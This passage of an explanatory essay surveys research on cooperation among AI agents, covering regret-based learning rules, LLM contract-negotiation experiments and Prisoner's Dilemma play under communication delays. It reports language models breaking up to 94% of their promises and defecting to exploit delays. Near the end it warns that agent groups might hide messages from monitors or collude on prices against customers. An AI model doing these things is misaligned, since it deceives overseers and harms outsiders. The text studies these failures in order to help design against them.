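However, regret ignores how a partner would have reacted. Suppose Bill and Rose swap caps in each of ten rounds and get 20 points each. If Bill had kept his cap every time and Rose had gone on giving hers away, he would have got 30, so his regret is 10. But she would probably have stopped. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, point out that only mutual defection leaves both players without regret in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It is also the only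 Nash equilibrium, so two agents that never cooperate meet both requirements. The model is therefore useful for miscoordination but not for an inability to commit.

### What such an agent can promise

Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek show how to build an agent that meets both requirements:

1. It starts by following a convention, such as "always choose X".
2. It keeps track of its regret.
3. If its regret passes a threshold, it abandons the convention for the rest of the game. From then on, it makes whichever choice does best against its partner's average behaviour so far.

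Regret here is measured against what the rule in step 3 would have earned. Another version, for the stricter measure, uses a different learning rule.

The threshold cannot be too low, because some conventions involve random choices, and bad luck can look like a broken agreement. Suppose each round is worth between 0 and 1 point, and the designers accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. Under the formula, the agent must then tolerate a regret of about 59 points in a game of 100 rounds, 187 in 1,000 and 592 in 10,000. The tolerated regret per round falls from 0.59 in the shortest game to 0.06 in the longest, so the guarantee is weak in short games.

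Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* that no learning algorithm reliably cooperates with all partners that adapt, even if each of those partners would cooperate with some fixed strategy. For example, a population might open every game with a secret sequence of moves and refuse to cooperate with anyone who gets it wrong. If the sequence has ten moves with two options each, a newcomer that guesses has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting it right.

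A newcomer that has watched members of the population play each other can do much better. In the method of Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, it copies their behaviour just long enough to learn what its partner wants. It then commits to a strategy that lets the partner get at least as much as before by responding as well as it can. A consistent partner will learn to respond well, so the newcomer no longer has to copy anyone. With two choices a round, each extra round of copying roughly quadruples the number of recorded games their guarantee requires, so copying for 5 rounds instead of 20 reduces that number more than a billionfold.

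Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin (2025), in *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents*, apply the model to AI assistants. They imagine a team leader, Alice, whose assistant keeps allocating work unfairly. Her colleagues stop telling it about their constraints, and it never asks. An assistant trained on conversations between people might not have learned how to respond, because people seldom treat each other this way. The example also shows why partners need to be consistent as well as compatible. If colleagues permanently shut out an assistant after one mistake, it would have to imitate a human perfectly from the start.

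### When the partner does not fit

The model doesn't cover an obstinate partner, because such a partner never learns. In the Chicken example, if A always holds firm and B falls back on a rule that minimises regret, B learns to give way and gets 32 a round instead of 30. This avoids a fight but rewards A, and any rival that knows about B's rule could copy A's behaviour. Sometimes refusing unfair demands would protect B better against imitators, though it would cause some fights.

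The best response therefore depends on why the partner doesn't behave as expected. Giving way makes sense if the partner is broken and cannot respond to incentives, but not if it is only pretending to be. B could look for signs of pretence, for example by checking whether A is more flexible with opponents that never give way. While unsure, B could also keep the stakes small and ask its owner before risking more.

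If an agent switches away from the convention permanently, a temporary malfunction can also end a good relationship. Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek leave open how well cooperation would survive such errors. One solution is to try the convention again in one round out of 50. If each round is worth at most 1 point, the agent loses no more than 0.02 points a round on average through these attempts, and they let a recovered partner resume cooperation.

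### Contracts that language models negotiate

If agents fight because they cannot trust each other's promises, someone could enforce those promises. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can use such enforcement.

In the game, players called Red and Blue each try to cross a board of 16 squares. Entering a square uses up a chip of the same colour, and each player starts with 14 chips of its own colour and 2 green ones. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points, plus 5 for each chip it has left. Players can promise to use their own chips for each other's moves, but they can break these promises. There are 80 boards. Both players can reach the goal without help on 20 of them, only Red can on 40, and neither can on the other 20.

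Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, played against copies of themselves. They broke 32% of their promises on average, but the rate ranged from 1% for Haiku to 94% for Qwen-3-30B.

Wyse and colleagues then let the players negotiate one of three kinds of contract before they moved:

- **A contract in code** lists the squares each player will pay for. Software makes the payments automatically, and a player that cannot pay scores zero.
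- **A contract in ordinary language** covers the same kind of deal, but another language model reads the negotiation and decides which moves it covers.
- **A points contract** transfers up to 20 of the points that a player earns by reaching the goal.

Contracts written in code raised the players' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On the boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished 79% of the time with these contracts, compared with 61% without a contract.

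With contracts in ordinary language, both players finished only 46% of the time, so a vague contract was worse than none. Contracts in code and in ordinary language covered about the same number of squares, roughly 1.3 per player, but each player needed help with two, so they still had to make further deals. They proposed 3.0 deals a game when the contract was in code but only 1.4 when it was in ordinary language. When they turned a deal down, they usually said that the contract already gave them what they needed. They seem to have thought that the contract covered more than it did.

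The results were also weak on the boards where only Red could finish alone. Red needs six chips to cross, so it can finish alone with ten chips left and 70 points, while Blue gets nothing. If Red uses a chip to cover one of Blue's squares, Red ends with 65 points and Blue with 75. Red has no reason to do this without something in return, but if Blue promised it 10 points, Red would finish with 75 and Blue with 65, which is better for both than Red finishing alone.

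Without contracts, no model achieved such a result on any of these 40 boards. Contracts in code raised Blue's average score by 68% but made no significant difference to Red's. Wyse and colleagues suggest that Red found it hard to plan a new route and negotiate payment for it at the same time. Points contracts make compensation simpler, but many were lopsided, and in 39% of cases only one player was to receive any points.

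A strong agent that serves its owner well should not sign a contract that brings its owner nothing. Enforcement makes a good deal possible, but the agents still have to find one. Designers could help by giving them software that calculates what each side would get with and without a proposed deal.

The experiment also had a perfect enforcer, which Fearon's warring states lack. Most models played each board only once, and none played with a different model, so the size of these gains is uncertain.

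### Slow messages

Promises are also harder to enforce when retaliation takes time. *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026) tested two copies of a model in a Prisoner's Dilemma played continuously for 60 seconds. Each agent could change its choice every second, but the change took effect and became visible to the other agent only after a delay of up to 20 seconds. The agents knew about the delay and were told only to maximise their own reward.

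Each agent earned 3 points for mutual cooperation and 5 for defecting against a cooperator. With a 5-second delay, an agent can gain about 10 points by defecting for the roughly 5 seconds before retaliation arrives. One agent took its partner's lack of retaliation as patience and defected again.

For both GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, cooperation was highest with no delay, fell sharply at 5 or 10 seconds and partly recovered at 15 or 20. Nishimoto and colleagues explain this U-shape by two opposing effects of a longer delay, which makes defection more profitable but also slows the exchanges of retaliation that follow. They reproduced the pattern with a simple program that usually played tit-for-tat and otherwise defected more often as the delay grew.

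The recovery may partly reflect the design of the experiment. The agents could see only the last 15 seconds of play. With a 20-second delay, they could no longer see the original defection when the retaliation arrived, so they could not tell what had provoked it. A 20-second delay also leaves little time for a feud in a 60-second game. Nishimoto and colleagues ran only ten trials for each delay and gave all the agents the same agreeable but careless personality, so the result is not a reason to slow agents down on purpose.

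The drop at moderate delays matters more for designers. They could hold back each payment until the other side has had time to respond, and cancel it if that side objects. Neither side would then gain anything by acting before the other could react, even on a slow connection.

### Who is able to apply each remedy

Many of these remedies assume that someone has authority over both agents. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) sort deployments by the degree of common authority over the agents. One organisation may control every agent, as when an insurer uses several agents to process claims. Several organisations may share a marketplace and its rules. Or agents may meet on the open internet, where no central authority governs them.

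The table applies these categories to three of the remedies.

| Remedy | One organisation controls every agent | Organisations share rules | Open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain spiteful agents | It can retrain all of them | Each can retrain its own and require tests of the others | Each can retrain only its own |
| Follow a common convention | It can impose one | They can write one into the rules | Agents have to learn one by observing others |
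| Enforce contracts | Its own software can do this | The marketplace can do this | Agents need an outside enforcer that both accept |

Reid and colleagues advise organisations to identify a system's category before deciding whether to deploy it. An agent that has worked well inside one company may have relied on controls that are absent when it deals with outsiders. Flawed partners are hardest to correct on the open internet, so an agent's own caution matters most there.

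### The costs of generosity, enforcement and cooperation

An agent that cooperates too readily may get poor results for its owner. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok judge success by "altruistic regret", which counts only the partner's losses. They expect outcomes that are good for the partner to usually be good for the agent too. But in Chicken, an agent that always gives way would score perfectly, because its partner would always get its favourite outcome. Designers should therefore measure both sides' results and include partners that try to exploit generosity.

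Enforcement can strengthen threats as well as promises, as Clifton warns. Requiring both sides to sign a contract would not prevent this, because a threatener whose target refuses to sign could sign with someone else. For the extortionist described earlier, destroying A's records costs 4 and brings no gain once A has refused to pay. But the extortionist could sign a contract with an accomplice, promising to pay 10 if it fails to carry out the threat. It would then rather destroy the records than back down, provided the accomplice cannot cancel the payment. An enforcer could guard against this by rejecting contracts that reward anyone for harming people who have not signed.

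Agents can also cooperate in harmful ways. Reid and colleagues warn that groups of agents might hide their messages from monitors or gain abilities that no single agent has.

Tests that reward agents only for reaching agreement could make this worse. Suppose two sellers' agents agree to keep prices high, which earns each seller 10 and costs their customers 30. A test that measured only the sellers' gains would count this as a success. Designers should include such cases in training and testing, and give agents credit for refusing a deal when outsiders would lose more than the parties gain.
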